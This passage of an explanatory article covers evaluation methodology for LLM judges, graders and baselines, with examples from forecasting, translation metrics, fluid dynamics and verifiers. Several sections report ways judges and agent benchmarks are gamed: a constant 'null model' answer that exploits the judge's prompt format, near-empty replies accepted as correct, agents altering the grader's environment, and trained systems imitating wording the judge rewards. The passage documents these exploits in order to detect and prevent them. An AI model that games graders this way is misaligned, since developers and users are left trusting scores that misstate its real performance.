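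| BLEURT-20 | 0.959 (21st) | 9.3% (3rd) |
| BLEU | 0.942 (27th) | 1.6% (32nd) |

BLEU's averages follow the human averages closely, yet it saves almost no labels. Averaging over 1,120 passages cancels most of a metric's random errors, so a metric can rank systems well even if it is nearly useless on any single passage. To save labels, it has to predict how the human scores differ from passage to passage. Ranking the metrics by labels saved also gives a different order than ranking them by Kendall's tau, which depends on how many pairs of systems a metric puts in the right order. For English–German, COMET-20 came first of 31 metrics by tau but tenth by labels saved.

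A high correlation between averages doesn't guarantee that a metric gets the size of each difference right, so it isn't enough to show that the metric can replace people entirely. When Gao and colleagues used the LLM-based metric GEMBA without human labels, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. With the correction, the intervals contained it about 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human labels alone.

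Gao and colleagues also counted how many labels each metric saved in repeated samples, and these counts correlated with the calculated share at between 0.86 and 0.99. But they measured savings against using no metric, so the figures don't show how much of a metric's saving a simple measure such as length would have achieved.

Very small labeled samples can produce false positives, because the developer has to estimate both the weight and the margin of error from them. In simulations with 20 labels and no real difference between the systems, the standard test gave a false positive up to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The rate stayed close to 5% with a permutation test, which randomly reverses the signs of the differences and recalculates the result each time.

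### The alternative annotator test

Some researchers want to know whether an LLM can take a human annotator's place, not how many labels it saves. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test for this. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one annotator. On each item, compare how well the LLM and that annotator agree with the remaining annotators.
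2. Calculate the share of items on which the LLM does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the LLM. Ties count toward both.
3. Test whether the LLM's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance for the LLM's lower cost. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
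4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for multiple tests. The LLM passes if it wins against at least half of them.

For example, suppose three annotators label a review positive, positive and negative, and the LLM labels it positive. The LLM beats the third annotator because it agrees with both of the others, while the third annotator agrees with neither. It ties with each of the first two because the LLM and that annotator each agree with one of the two remaining annotators.

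On eight of ten datasets, at least one of six LLMs passed. The result depends heavily on the allowance. With an allowance below 0.05, almost every model failed on almost every dataset, and above 0.3 almost every model passed.

An LLM can pass this test without adding any information. In SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries, experts gave 89% of summaries the top score of 5 for consistency with the article. The small model Mistral 7B passed the test for consistency because it also gave mostly 5s. It did at least as well as the left-out annotator on 87% of summaries, compared with about 45% for the other models, which gave far fewer 5s.

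A constant grader that always answered "5" would do even better. It would tie with an annotator whenever that annotator gave a 5, so it would match or beat the annotator on at least 89% of summaries. The annotators could be ahead by at most 11 points on average, which is within the allowance of 20, so the constant grader would pass. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight when the labels are this unbalanced.

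An informative grader can also fail. If its scores were always exactly one point below the annotators' average, it would often lose to the left-out annotator, although its correlation with the average would be perfect and it could save almost all of the labels. Across SummEval's four criteria, the models that did best on the test had the lowest correlations with the human scores:

| Model | At least as good as an annotator | Correlation with humans | Labels saved (calculated) |
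|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 0.12 | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 58% | 0.36 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 0.54 | 29% |

None of these models passed overall. On a smaller sample, adding four rated examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's share from 48% to 76%, and it passed. Calderon and colleagues attribute this to the examples bringing the models' scores closer to the range the experts used. Prediction-powered inference makes a similar correction automatically, so a grader that fails only because it is too strict can still save labels.

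Passing also depends on how much the annotators agree. On a task with 16 categories, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the majority label on only 39% of items but still passed, because pairs of annotators agreed on only 33%. Even an LLM that passes may consistently score too high or too low, so a developer who wants an accurate average still has to correct its scores with human labels.

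## How can scores and baselines be gamed?

The tests so far assume that scoring doesn't change the forecasts or answers being scored. But forecasters can choose forecasts that suit the score, and developers can train a system to give answers that suit the grader. Either can raise a score without improving anything else.

### Skill scores that reward dishonest forecasts

Forecasters hedge when they report a probability other than the one they believe. Proper scores such as the Brier score give them no incentive to hedge, but Murphy showed in 1973 that turning the Brier score into a skill score can create one.

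Suppose it rains on 10% of days, so the baseline forecast is always 10%, and a forecaster believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 30%. The forecaster's employer calculates a skill score for each day separately and then averages the daily results. The baseline's Brier score is 0.81 on a wet day and 0.01 on a dry day. If the forecaster reports a probability *r*, the expected skill score is therefore

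1 − 0.3 × (1 − *r*)² / 0.81 − 0.7 × *r*² / 0.01

| Report | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected skill score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (honest) | 0.210 | −5.48 |
| 10% (same as the baseline) | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.5% (best for skill) | 0.297 | 0.63 |

The honest forecast has the best expected Brier score but the worst expected skill score. A report of about 0.005 maximizes expected skill. The baseline is nearly perfect on dry days, so dividing by its score makes an error on a dry day count 81 times as much as an equal error on a wet day. The odds that maximize expected skill are always 1/81 of the odds the forecaster believes, so someone who is 90% sure of rain would get the best expected skill score by reporting 10%.

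The solution is to average the Brier scores first and divide afterwards. If the employer divides by a number fixed in advance, such as the baseline's long-run Brier score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, the division only rescales the average, and the forecaster again does best by forecasting honestly. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that this works only if the base rate comes from different data. If the employer uses the frequency of rain on the days being scored, the weather on those days also changes the divisor, and some incentive to hedge remains.

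Murphy found that this remaining incentive is modest and shrinks as the number of forecasts grows, making the skill score nearly proper from about 100 forecasts. The incentive shrinks similarly in the example if the employer divides by the baseline's actual average score on the same days. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30% every day, and that the days are independent, does best by reporting 15% with 10 days and 29% with 100. A benchmark has the same problem as the daily skill scores if it divides each item's score by a baseline's score on that item before averaging.

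Scores for yes-or-no forecasts also influence what forecasters say. The meteorologists Wilson and Ebert call a score consistent if forecasters score best by following the decision rule they were given, such as "say yes when the probability is above 50%". Accuracy is consistent with that rule, but Youden's J is not, because an extra alarm raises the expected J whenever the event is more likely than its base rate. If Finley's employers had rewarded him by J, his best strategy would have been to forecast a tornado whenever the chance was above the base rate of 1.8%.

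J gives every constant forecast the same score, a property that meteorologists call equitability. Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that a proper score for probabilities can't be equitable if it is a simple average over forecasts. Under an equitable score, a forecaster who believed the base rate applied tomorrow would expect to score just as well by reporting 90% instead. Some uninformative forecasts therefore get better proper scores than others. In the rain example, always forecasting 50% has a long-run skill score of −1.78 relative to always forecasting 10%. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest requiring a forecast to beat the best uninformative forecast.

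### A constant answer that outscored the best models

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested a constant answerer rather than a constant grader. Their "null model" gives every question the same answer. They submitted it to three benchmarks judged by a 2023 version of GPT-4. On AlpacaEval 2.0 (805 instructions) and Arena-Hard-Auto (500), the judge compares each answer with one from a reference model. On MT-Bench (80 questions), they had the judge rate first-turn answers from 1 to 10.

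| System | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw win rate | Arena-Hard-Auto win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null model, written by hand | 76.8% | 59.5% | 67.2% | 7.75 |
| Null model, refined by search | 86.5% | 76.9% | 83.0% | 9.55 |
| Best verified model, October 2024 | 57.5% | 51.3% | 82.6% | 8.96 |

The null model's answer had nothing to do with any of the questions, so human raters would have given it no wins at all.

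Simpler constant replies that praised their own accuracy and completeness won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The successful reply instead exploited the way the benchmark inserts answers into the judge's prompt, which led the judge to misread what it was comparing. Zheng and colleagues refined this reply by making random changes and keeping those that raised the judge's preference for it. They did this on a separate public set of questions, so the attack didn't require access to the benchmark's questions.

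These benchmarks also rank ordinary models in much the same order as human voters do. Both results can be true because the ranking comparison includes only models that answer the question. Anyone reading the null model's answers would notice the trick immediately, but Zheng and colleagues warn that a determined cheater could make it less obvious.

### How newer judges fare

Some later judges accept replies with almost no content as correct. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) measured how often this happens. GPT-4o wrongly accepted replies consisting only of punctuation up to 35% of the time. The open models Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B wrongly accepted stock phrases that introduce a solution, with no solution after them, at rates as high as 60% to 90%. Claude 4 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 were also vulnerable. Judges that the researchers trained to resist these replies did much better,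 so the weakness is at least partly fixable. All of the vulnerable judges are now old, and the best current ones may have much lower error rates.

*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) includes a test that gives a judge two identical answers, between which it should have no preference. A judge can pass this test and still be of little use. In one study, the results met every requirement for identical answers but missed both strict requirements for usefulness.

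### Length-controlled win rates

AlpacaEval's main figure is a length-controlled win rate, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024 because LLM judges tended to favor longer answers. It comes from a logistic regression on the judge's preferences:

log-odds of winning = model effect + length effect + question effect

The length effect depends on how much longer the model's answer is than the reference model's, but the influence of extreme differences is limited. The question effect accounts for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting the regression, AlpacaEval sets the length effect to zero and averages the predicted chances of winning. The result estimates how often the judge would prefer the model's answers if they were as long as the reference answers.

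Suppose a model wins 68% of comparisons, which is log-odds of 0.75, and its answers are long enough to add 0.75 to the log-odds. If we ignore the question effect, its length-controlled win rate is 50%. Another model that wins only 50% of comparisons, with answers short enough to subtract 0.75 from the log-odds, has a length-controlled win rate of 68%.

The length correction removes most of the benefit of padding an answer, but it helped the null model. Because the null model's reply was short, the correction compensated for its length and raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%. The hand-written version gained 17 points. Crediting a short answer makes sense if it won despite its length, but the null model's wins had nothing to do with the quality of its answer.

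Controlling for length leaves the judge's other preferences in place, such as for headings, lists or a confident tone. Developers can add these features to the regression, but only the ones they have thought of and can measure. If padding an answer no longer raises its score, a system trained to win will tend to exploit the preferences that the regression doesn't control for.

The correction compares models as if their answers were equally long, so it can also remove some of the credit for real quality when longer answers are better because they are more complete. A fixed penalty on length would be cruder, and on RewardBench, where the preferred answer is usually the shorter one, it would reinforce the existing shortcut of choosing the shorter answer. The regression also doesn't use human labels, so it can't show that the preferences left after the correction reflect quality. Showing this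 requires a nested comparison with human labels, using length as the baseline.

### Agents that do nothing

Many benchmarks for AI agents check only the final state of a simulated environment. τ-bench, for example, tests customer service agents for an airline and a shop. Some customers ask for something the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The database should then stay unchanged, so an agent can pass by doing nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returned empty responses would pass 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. A GPT-4o agent passed 35% of the airline tasks.

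As in Finley's tornado forecasts, the problem is the base rate, which here is the share of impossible requests. Doing nothing is like always forecasting "no tornado". The GPT-4o agent's skill score relative to doing nothing is (35 − 38) / (100 − 38) = −0.05. This negative score doesn't show that the agent was useless, because doing nothing can't complete any request that requires action. Separate pass rates for possible and impossible requests would make this clear, since doing nothing would get 0% on the possible requests and 100% on the impossible ones.

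Zhu and colleagues examined ten benchmarks and found flaws in how seven of them determined success. On WebArena, which tests agents on websites, an LLM judge accepted empty replies to questions whose correct answer was "N/A".

Other benchmarks reward well-presented submissions even when the content is wrong. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, audited their own ComtradeBench, in which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The grader checked the format of a submission and the agent's description of it, but never compared the records with the correct ones. An empty file with a tidy log scored 0.648 out of 1, and invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct records.

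The software around the model also did all the difficult work, such as retrying failed requests and removing duplicates. A script without any language model scored 96.8 out of 100, while the models Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5. Fixing the grader alone left all the models tied, because the software still did that work. When the researchers gave the work to the models and compared the records with the correct ones, the scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974.

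Agents that attack the grader can score much higher than agents that do nothing. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, had an AI system search ten popular agent benchmarks for ways to score without solving tasks. It achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them. The most common serious flaws were that agents could change the environment the grader ran in, or produce output that the grader trusted. An automated repair stopped nearly all of the original attacks, but a second search found new ones. The share of vulnerable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, and three rounds of repair brought it below 10% on those four.

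### Run useless systems through the grader first

The cheapest precaution is to grade some systems that should fail before grading any real ones:

- An empty system returns nothing or takes no action.
- A constant system gives the same plausible answer every time.
- A random system picks answers or actions without reading the task.

In their checklist, Wang and colleagues recommend running an agent that gives empty responses on every task, and they treat any score above zero as a flaw in the grader. That standard is too strict when doing nothing is part of the right response, or when a system can guess from a few options. In those cases, developers can publish the score from doing nothing or guessing as a baseline. *EmbodiedLab* (2026) reports such a baseline for a benchmark in which agents have to run experiments to find an answer. The best single answer an agent could give without an experiment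 is close enough to pass in only 4% of cases on average.

Developers also need to grade a solution they know is correct, because a grader that fails everything would pass all the tests above. *Zero2Repo* (2026), a benchmark for writing software from scratch, requires each task's grader to accept a working reference program and reject an empty one, a hollow one and versions with deliberate bugs. These checks found faults that simpler ones had missed, including a test suite that accepted a program that broke one of the task's stated rules.

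*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) also tests the grader's individual checks. The researchers delete one check at a time and confirm that some faulty solution then passes, which shows that the check was needed. They also had coding agents write new graders. These graders erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, which no test with useless systems would have revealed.

A grader that passes these tests can still be vulnerable to deliberate attack. AlpacaEval's judge would have passed a test with simple constant replies, since self-praising replies of this kind won less than 1% of comparisons.

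### Added information can disappear under optimization

The information that a grader adds depends on which answers it grades. If half of the answers are correct, the invented grader with a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20 adds 0.28 bits per answer to the base rate. Suppose a developer trains a system against this grader, and the system learns a style that gets 74% of its correct answers and 74% of its incorrect answers passed. Half of its answers are still correct, but the verdicts no longer contain any information about which ones. A developer who still relied on the old hit and false-alarm rates would estimate the system's accuracy as (0.74 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 90%.

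Optimization can also exploit errors that are too rare to matter in an ordinary test. Suppose 1% of a system's answers contain a phrase that makes the grader give full marks. A test on 200 answers would include about two of them, which would hardly affect the added information. But if a developer generates 100 answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score, about 63% of questions will have at least one answer with the phrase, and the phrase can determine which answer the developer keeps.

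The null-model experiment shows how large the change can be. The best verified model won 51.3% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, while one of the self-praising constant replies won less than 1%. In an equal mix of their answers, at least 98% of the winning answers would come from the real model, so a win would be excellent evidence of a real answer. The null model refined by search won 76.9%. If it replaced the self-praising reply in the mix, only 40% of the winning answers would come from the real model. A win would then be evidence that the answer was not from the real model, even with the same judge and questions.

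That was a deliberate attack, but ordinary attempts to improve a system can go wrong in a similar way. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated process that repeatedly revised an agent to raise its score from an LLM judge. The score rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, largely because the agent had begun to imitate wording that the judge rewarded. Earlier revisions had given no sign of this preference, and judging by the score alone, the increase looked like real progress. The developers refined a judge's prompt over six rounds, but this didn't solve the problem. In one case, their tuning fitted a judge to the ten examples they used rather than to human judgment in general.

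A more capable judge may not prevent gaming. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) studies training against judges that accept some wrong answers from the start, mostly with judges 1 to 16 times the size of the system in training. It notes that a judge that sees only a candidate answer may reward plausibility, so training can raise the acceptance rate while true accuracy stays flat. Researchers can track the two separately on tasks with known answers, such as school mathematics problems.

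A second LLM judge isn't necessarily an independent check. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained some systems against judges that reason before their verdict and others against judges that don't, then evaluated them all with another, "gold-standard" judge. Only the systems trained against reasoning judges did well. But they had learned to produce adversarial outputs, which also scored highly on Arena-Hard, and even a judge as strong as GPT-4.1 was vulnerable.

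Developers therefore need to measure added information again after optimization, using new human labels or known answers for the new outputs. The correction with a small labeled sample still works if the labels come from these outputs, but in the example where the grader passes 74% of both right and wrong answers, using the grader would no longer reduce the number of labels needed. Labels from before training would be misleading. The grader's pass rate matched the true accuracy of 50% before training, so the correction would be zero and the developer would estimate the new accuracy at 74%.

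## How does a badly chosen baseline mislead?

A comparison can mislead even when nobody tries to game the scores. If the baseline leaves out something obvious, or has far less computing power than the system under test, the system gets credit for an improvement it didn't make.

### Pooling places with different base rates

Suppose it rains on 10% of days in one town and 90% in another. A forecaster who knows only these rates always says 10% in the dry town and 90% in the wet one, which gives a Brier score of 0.09 in both. A baseline that always forecasts the two-town average of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, so the forecaster's skill score is 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64. Against a baseline of each town's own average, the skill score is zero.

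Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, simulated two islands where the weather was unpredictable and found that the apparent skill grew as their climates moved apart. The table shows the effect for two towns with equal numbers of days and a forecaster who knows only each town's average:

| Base rates | Skill score against the pooled average | AUC for both towns together | AUC within each town |
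|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 40% and 60% | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 30% and 70% | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 20% and 80% | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Real forecasts show a similar effect. Hamill and Juras scored forecasts from 25 winters that predicted whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day at locations across the United States. They used the equitable threat score, which measures hits beyond those expected by chance and equals 1 for perfect forecasts. The score was about 0.415 when they pooled all locations, but only about 0.28 when they sorted the locations into six groups by how often such rain falls and averaged the groups' scores.

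Some of this gap may come from weighting. Pooling gives more influence to places where the event is common, and the forecasts were better in those places. In another simulation, forecasts had no skill on one island and scored 0.53 on the other. The average of the two scores was 0.27, but the pooled score was 0.50. The second island supplied more than 98% of the hits.

When answers from several models are pooled, a grader can score well by recognizing which model wrote each answer. Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly and model B 40%, and a grader passes everything by A and fails everything by B. With equal numbers of answers from each model, the grader has an accuracy of 70%, a balanced accuracy of 0.71 and a kappa of 0.40, yet it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one by the same model. Balanced accuracy and kappa would expose a grader that gave every answer the same verdict,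 but they don't expose this one, whose verdict depends only on the model.

Recognizing easy tasks has the same effect, and it let translation metrics achieve a high pooled correlation without access to the translation. Comparing scores from two different pools can also mislead. For example, the AI Scientist's developers compared the F1 of their automated reviewer with a human F1 from a conference that accepted fewer papers.

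The remedy is to include the model and the task in the baseline, or to calculate the AUC separately for each model and task. Hamill and Juras also recommend checking that a forecast of the local averages gets a skill score of zero. A developer can do a similar check for graders by scoring a fake grader that gives every answer its model's average.

These averages should come from separate data. A baseline fitted to the test answers matches them too closely, which makes the grader look worse. With ten answers per group, the baseline's Brier score is on average 10% too low, so even a forecaster who knew each group's true base rate would get a skill score of about −0.11.

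### Earthquake alarms and the wrong kind of chance

Some seismologists test earthquake predictions by keeping the alarms fixed and shuffling the times of the earthquakes. If the alarms catch more real earthquakes than shuffled ones, the predictions appear to work.

*Testing earthquake predictions* (Luen and Stark, 2008) showed that a trivial rule passes this test. After every earthquake of magnitude 5.5 or more, the rule predicts another at least as large within 50 km and 21 days. Between 2000 and 2004 it predicted 85 of the world's 2,013 earthquakes of that size, or about 4%, not counting any that followed a larger earthquake nearby. In 1,000 shuffles, the same alarms never predicted more than 48.

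The rule succeeds because earthquakes cluster, and shuffling their times breaks up the clusters. The test also keeps the alarms fixed, although different earthquakes would have triggered different alarms. Luen and Stark recommend leaving the real earthquakes as they are and comparing the predictions with a simple rule like this one. Both sets of alarms should cover the same share of space and time for the comparison to be fair, since an alarm that is always on everywhere catches every earthquake.

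Well-known predictions have relied on similar tests. In 1999, Kossobokov and colleagues reported that they had predicted four of the five earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more around the Pacific between 1992 and 1997, and put the probability of doing so by chance below 1%. Their calculation assumed that earthquakes don't cluster in time, so it couldn't show whether the predictions were good.

Shuffling a grader's verdicts can create the same problem. In the example of 200 answers, the grader that responded only to length agreed with 66% of the labels. If we shuffle its verdicts among all the answers, agreement averages 50% and typically varies by about 3.5 points, so 66% looks highly significant. If we shuffle the verdicts only among answers of the same length, agreement still averages 66%, so the result is no evidence that the grader detects anything beyond length.

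A random guess is also too weak a baseline for judges that try to find the step where an AI agent's run went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, a 2026 audit of such benchmarks, found that replaying the run could confirm a decisive step for only 11.1% of failures on τ-bench, the customer service benchmark. The other labels are set by convention, and where few failures have a decisive step, the labelled step is almost always the one where the agent gave up. A rule that used only a step's position could score 0.88 on one set of 34 failed runs, but such rules did little better than guessing on failures with a confirmed step.

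### Weak rivals in fluid dynamics

Engineers use partial differential equations to describe how air and water move. Standard numerical methods solve these equations approximately, and many researchers have tried to solve them faster with neural networks. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 82 papers that compared the two approaches on fluid-related equations. Of these, 76 reported that machine learning did better, 4 that it did worse, and 2 that the results were similar or mixed. McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76 favorable papers (79%) had used a weak baseline, 2 may have, and 14 had made a fair comparison.

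They applied two rules:

- **Compare at equal accuracy or equal running time.** A standard method can run faster if it uses a coarser grid. Without this rule, a method could appear to be many times faster than itself.
- **Use an efficient standard method for the equation in question.** The best method can be orders of magnitude faster than a poor one.

McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines. In seven, the standard method did better. Kochkov and colleagues' method went from up to 80 times faster than the standard one to slightly slower, and Tang and colleagues' from 12 times faster to between 35 and 500 times slower. The advantage reported in the most cited paper, by Li and colleagues, fell from a factor of 1,000 to 7. The ten comparisons came mostly from highly cited papers on one- and two-dimensional problems, so they don't show how many results would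 reverse across the field.

Later work with stronger baselines found that neural networks have advantages. *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (Huang and Stuart, 2026) compared them with standard methods suited to each of three problems, which were underground flow, fluid motion over time, and air pressure on vehicles. The networks were faster at low to moderate accuracy on all three, but the standard methods did better at high accuracy.

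Huang and Stuart deliberately did not count the computing time needed for training. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted it for an underground flow problem. With 1,000 training examples, the network had to solve about 30,000 new cases on a coarse grid, or 900,000 on a fine one, before it saved any computing time overall. A developer who trains a grader to reduce human labeling has to make the same kind of calculation, because the training labels also cost money.

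Missing baselines are a problem outside fluid dynamics too. *Context Parroting* tested large pretrained models that predict how physical systems evolve. A naive method that copied earlier parts of the sequence scored higher than the leading models.

### Choosing the baseline before seeing the results

Researchers often have several reasonable baselines and can choose which to emphasize after seeing the results. In three of the papers that McGreivy and Hakim reviewed, the abstract used a weaker baseline than the results section or appendix.

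McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers leave out unfavorable comparisons. Of the 76 papers that claimed a win, 61 reported the comparison of speed or compute in the abstract. They then randomly sampled 60 papers about another type of neural network, which researchers generally know to be slower than standard methods. Only 5 of those gave the comparison in the abstract, and only 7 gave it anywhere.

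Even an honest researcher can mislead by choosing the baseline after seeing the results. Suppose a grader is exactly as good as each of five baselines, and chance typically moves each measured difference by 3 points. If the differences are independent, a researcher who picks the lowest-scoring baseline will make the grader look better by about 3.5 points on average, and a critic who picks the highest-scoring one will make it look worse by the same amount.

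The choice of test data can matter as much as the choice of baseline. Huang, Wang and colleagues compared published results for two kinds of neural network, the Fourier neural operator and the U-Net. The Fourier neural operator outperformed the U-Net on every task in one benchmark, 43% of tasks in another and 20% in a third.

Developers can avoid these problems by writing down the baselines, test data and measure before they run the comparison, and then reporting every result. If they want to use only the best of several baselines, they can select it on separate data. McGreivy and Hakim also suggest that journals review and accept studies before the experiments begin, so that publication doesn't depend on the results.

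### Verifiers and majority voting at equal cost

A verifier is a grader that picks the best of several answers to the same question. Running it takes computing power that the developer could instead use to generate more answers and take a majority vote. The fair baseline is therefore majority voting with the same total computing power.

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) studied verifiers that write out their reasoning. If each check is twice as long as a solution and the verifier checks every solution 32 times, a verified solution takes 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 times as much compute as an unverified one. On competition mathematics with Llama 3.1 8B, the verifier needed 8 times as much compute as majority voting to match it, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8%. It looked efficient when compared by number of solutions, because it matched voting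 with a quarter as many.

Verification is more useful when the problems are hard. On AIME 2024, an advanced high-school mathematics exam, the verifier's success rate was almost twice that of voting, although it needed 256 times the compute. Voting eventually stops improving, so even a developer with a large budget can't get the same benefit by adding votes.

Cheaper verifiers can beat voting at almost the same cost if they work together with it. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained a small model that reads each solution once and returns a score. The table gives accuracy in percent on three mathematics tests and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions:

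| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote of 32 | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Verifier's top choice of 32 | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Vote and verifier combined | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

The verifier alone did worse than voting on all three mathematics tests, but combining the two did better than voting alone on every test. The verifier therefore added information even though it scored below the baseline. On AIME 2025, it added only 2% to the compute used to generate the solutions, less than generating one more solution would have. The combination beat a single solution by 17.2 points on that test, but voting alone beat it by 14.7, so adding the verifier gained 2.5 points.

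It isn't always obvious what equal cost means. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026) tested a system that answers a question only if its judges accept every step of the reasoning. It answered 35% of 100 GPQA questions, and 87.6% of those answers were right. Majority voting with eight solutions, answering only when enough of them agreed, got 82.9% right when it answered the same share of questions. The difference was 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so either method could be better.

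Voting over eight solutions matched the system's budget only in tokens written. Counting the text the judges read as well would have allowed 19 solutions. With 30 solutions, about 1.6 times the total budget, voting answered 41% of questions and got 92.7% of those right, although this test ignored solutions that failed to give an answer.

Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, report that their method is more accurate on average than several alternatives and generates fewer tokens. But counting generated tokens leaves out the verifier's computation. Their main verifier has about 7 billion parameters and the model generating the solutions has 1.5 billion, so the verifier needs nearly five times as much computation to read a token as the generator needs to write one. The omission matters little for a second verifier they tested, which has about 20 million parameters.

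The voting baseline should also be able to stop early if the verifier can. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), a verifier checked two answers, and more were generated only if it rejected both. The verifier matched or beat voting with up to three times fewer tokens, but the voting baseline always generated the full number of answers. Some of the saving may therefore come from stopping early, which voting could also do once one answer has a clear lead. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) includes this stronger baseline.

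The same study shows when a verifier can improve on majority voting. It used questions for which some of the 32 sampled answers were right and others wrong. On Countdown, a number puzzle, the verifier cut the share of wrong selections from 24.7% under majority voting to 3.1%. On grade-school mathematics problems, it was only about one percentage point more accurate than voting. When most of the sampled answers were right, voting was nearly perfect and the verifier did not improve on it.

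Voting can be a weak baseline. If a question has many valid answers, correct solutions may split the vote while a common mistake wins. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) studied such questions about cause and effect. A judge with 72 billion parameters wrote detailed critiques of the candidates but selected answers no more accurately than voting. Voting works poorly on these questions, so a tie with it is an especially bad result for the judge.

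Mathematical proofs can't be compared by their final answers, but a developer can ask a judge for several verdicts on each proof and combine them by voting. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) compares this method with OSVerify, a verification system made up of a proposer and a validator. Each method could reject at most 5% of valid proofs. On three benchmarks, voting with 16 samples caught 38%, 69% and 36% of invalid proofs, while OSVerify caught 70%, 85% and 58%. OSVerify also beat voting at every matched token budget, which is much better evidence for a verifier than a win with unlimited compute. On two of the benchmarks, a single verdict could meet the 5% limit only by passing every proof, so it caught no invalid ones.

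### Misreading partial-input baselines

When a partial-input baseline fails, people may conclude that the labels contain no shortcuts. Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built data that disprove this. They took a natural language inference dataset and inserted one code word into each premise and another into each hypothesis. The two words together gave away the label, as in this example:

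| | Hypothesis contains "x" | Hypothesis contains "y" | Hypothesis contains "z" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise contains "a" | implies | contradicts | neither |
| Premise contains "b" | contradicts | neither | implies |
| Premise contains "c" | neither | implies | contradicts |

Each code word appears equally often with each of the three labels, so a baseline that reads only the premise or only the hypothesis can't use the code words to beat chance. But a model that reads both can use them to be right every time without understanding either sentence.

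Graders may find shortcuts of this kind that are less artificial. If correct answers tend to repeat words from the question, a grader that reads both can measure the overlap, but a baseline that reads only the question or only the answer can't. Developers can test for this shortcut with a baseline that counts shared words, but they can't rule out every combination of question and answer features in advance.

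A successful partial-input baseline doesn't show that the grader uses the same shortcut. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tests whether judges that look for the faulty step in an agent's run rely on a misleading cue. It edits the run to move the cue but leaves the error in place. If the judge's answer changes, the cue must be responsible.

The same study separates the runs that only the judge gets right from those that only a simple predictor gets right. Suppose the predictor is right on 70 of 100 runs and the judge on 75. The judge may be right on the same 70 and 5 others, or it may avoid 25 of the predictor's mistakes and make 20 that the predictor doesn't. The difference in accuracy is 5 points in both cases, but in the second the two methods make very different mistakes, so a developer could benefit a lot from finding out when to trust each one.

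### Can a baseline be too strong?

A baseline may predict the labels well because it measures part of what makes an answer good. For example, complete answers tend to be longer, so a grader that checks for completeness has less to add in a nested comparison that starts with length.

Suppose half of a set of answers are complete, the labels depend only on completeness, and length predicts completeness correctly 95% of the time. Length reduces the uncertainty about each label from 1 bit to 0.29 bits, so even a perfect grader can add only 0.29 bits. If a developer then trains a system that pads its incomplete answers until length no longer predicts completeness, the same grader adds the full 1 bit. The 0.29 figure was correct for the original answers, but it greatly understated the grader's usefulness for the new ones.

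Even when a length baseline performs well, length may still be relevant to quality, and a grader may be right to favor longer answers. Testing the grader on long incomplete answers and short complete ones would show whether it checks for completeness or only counts words.

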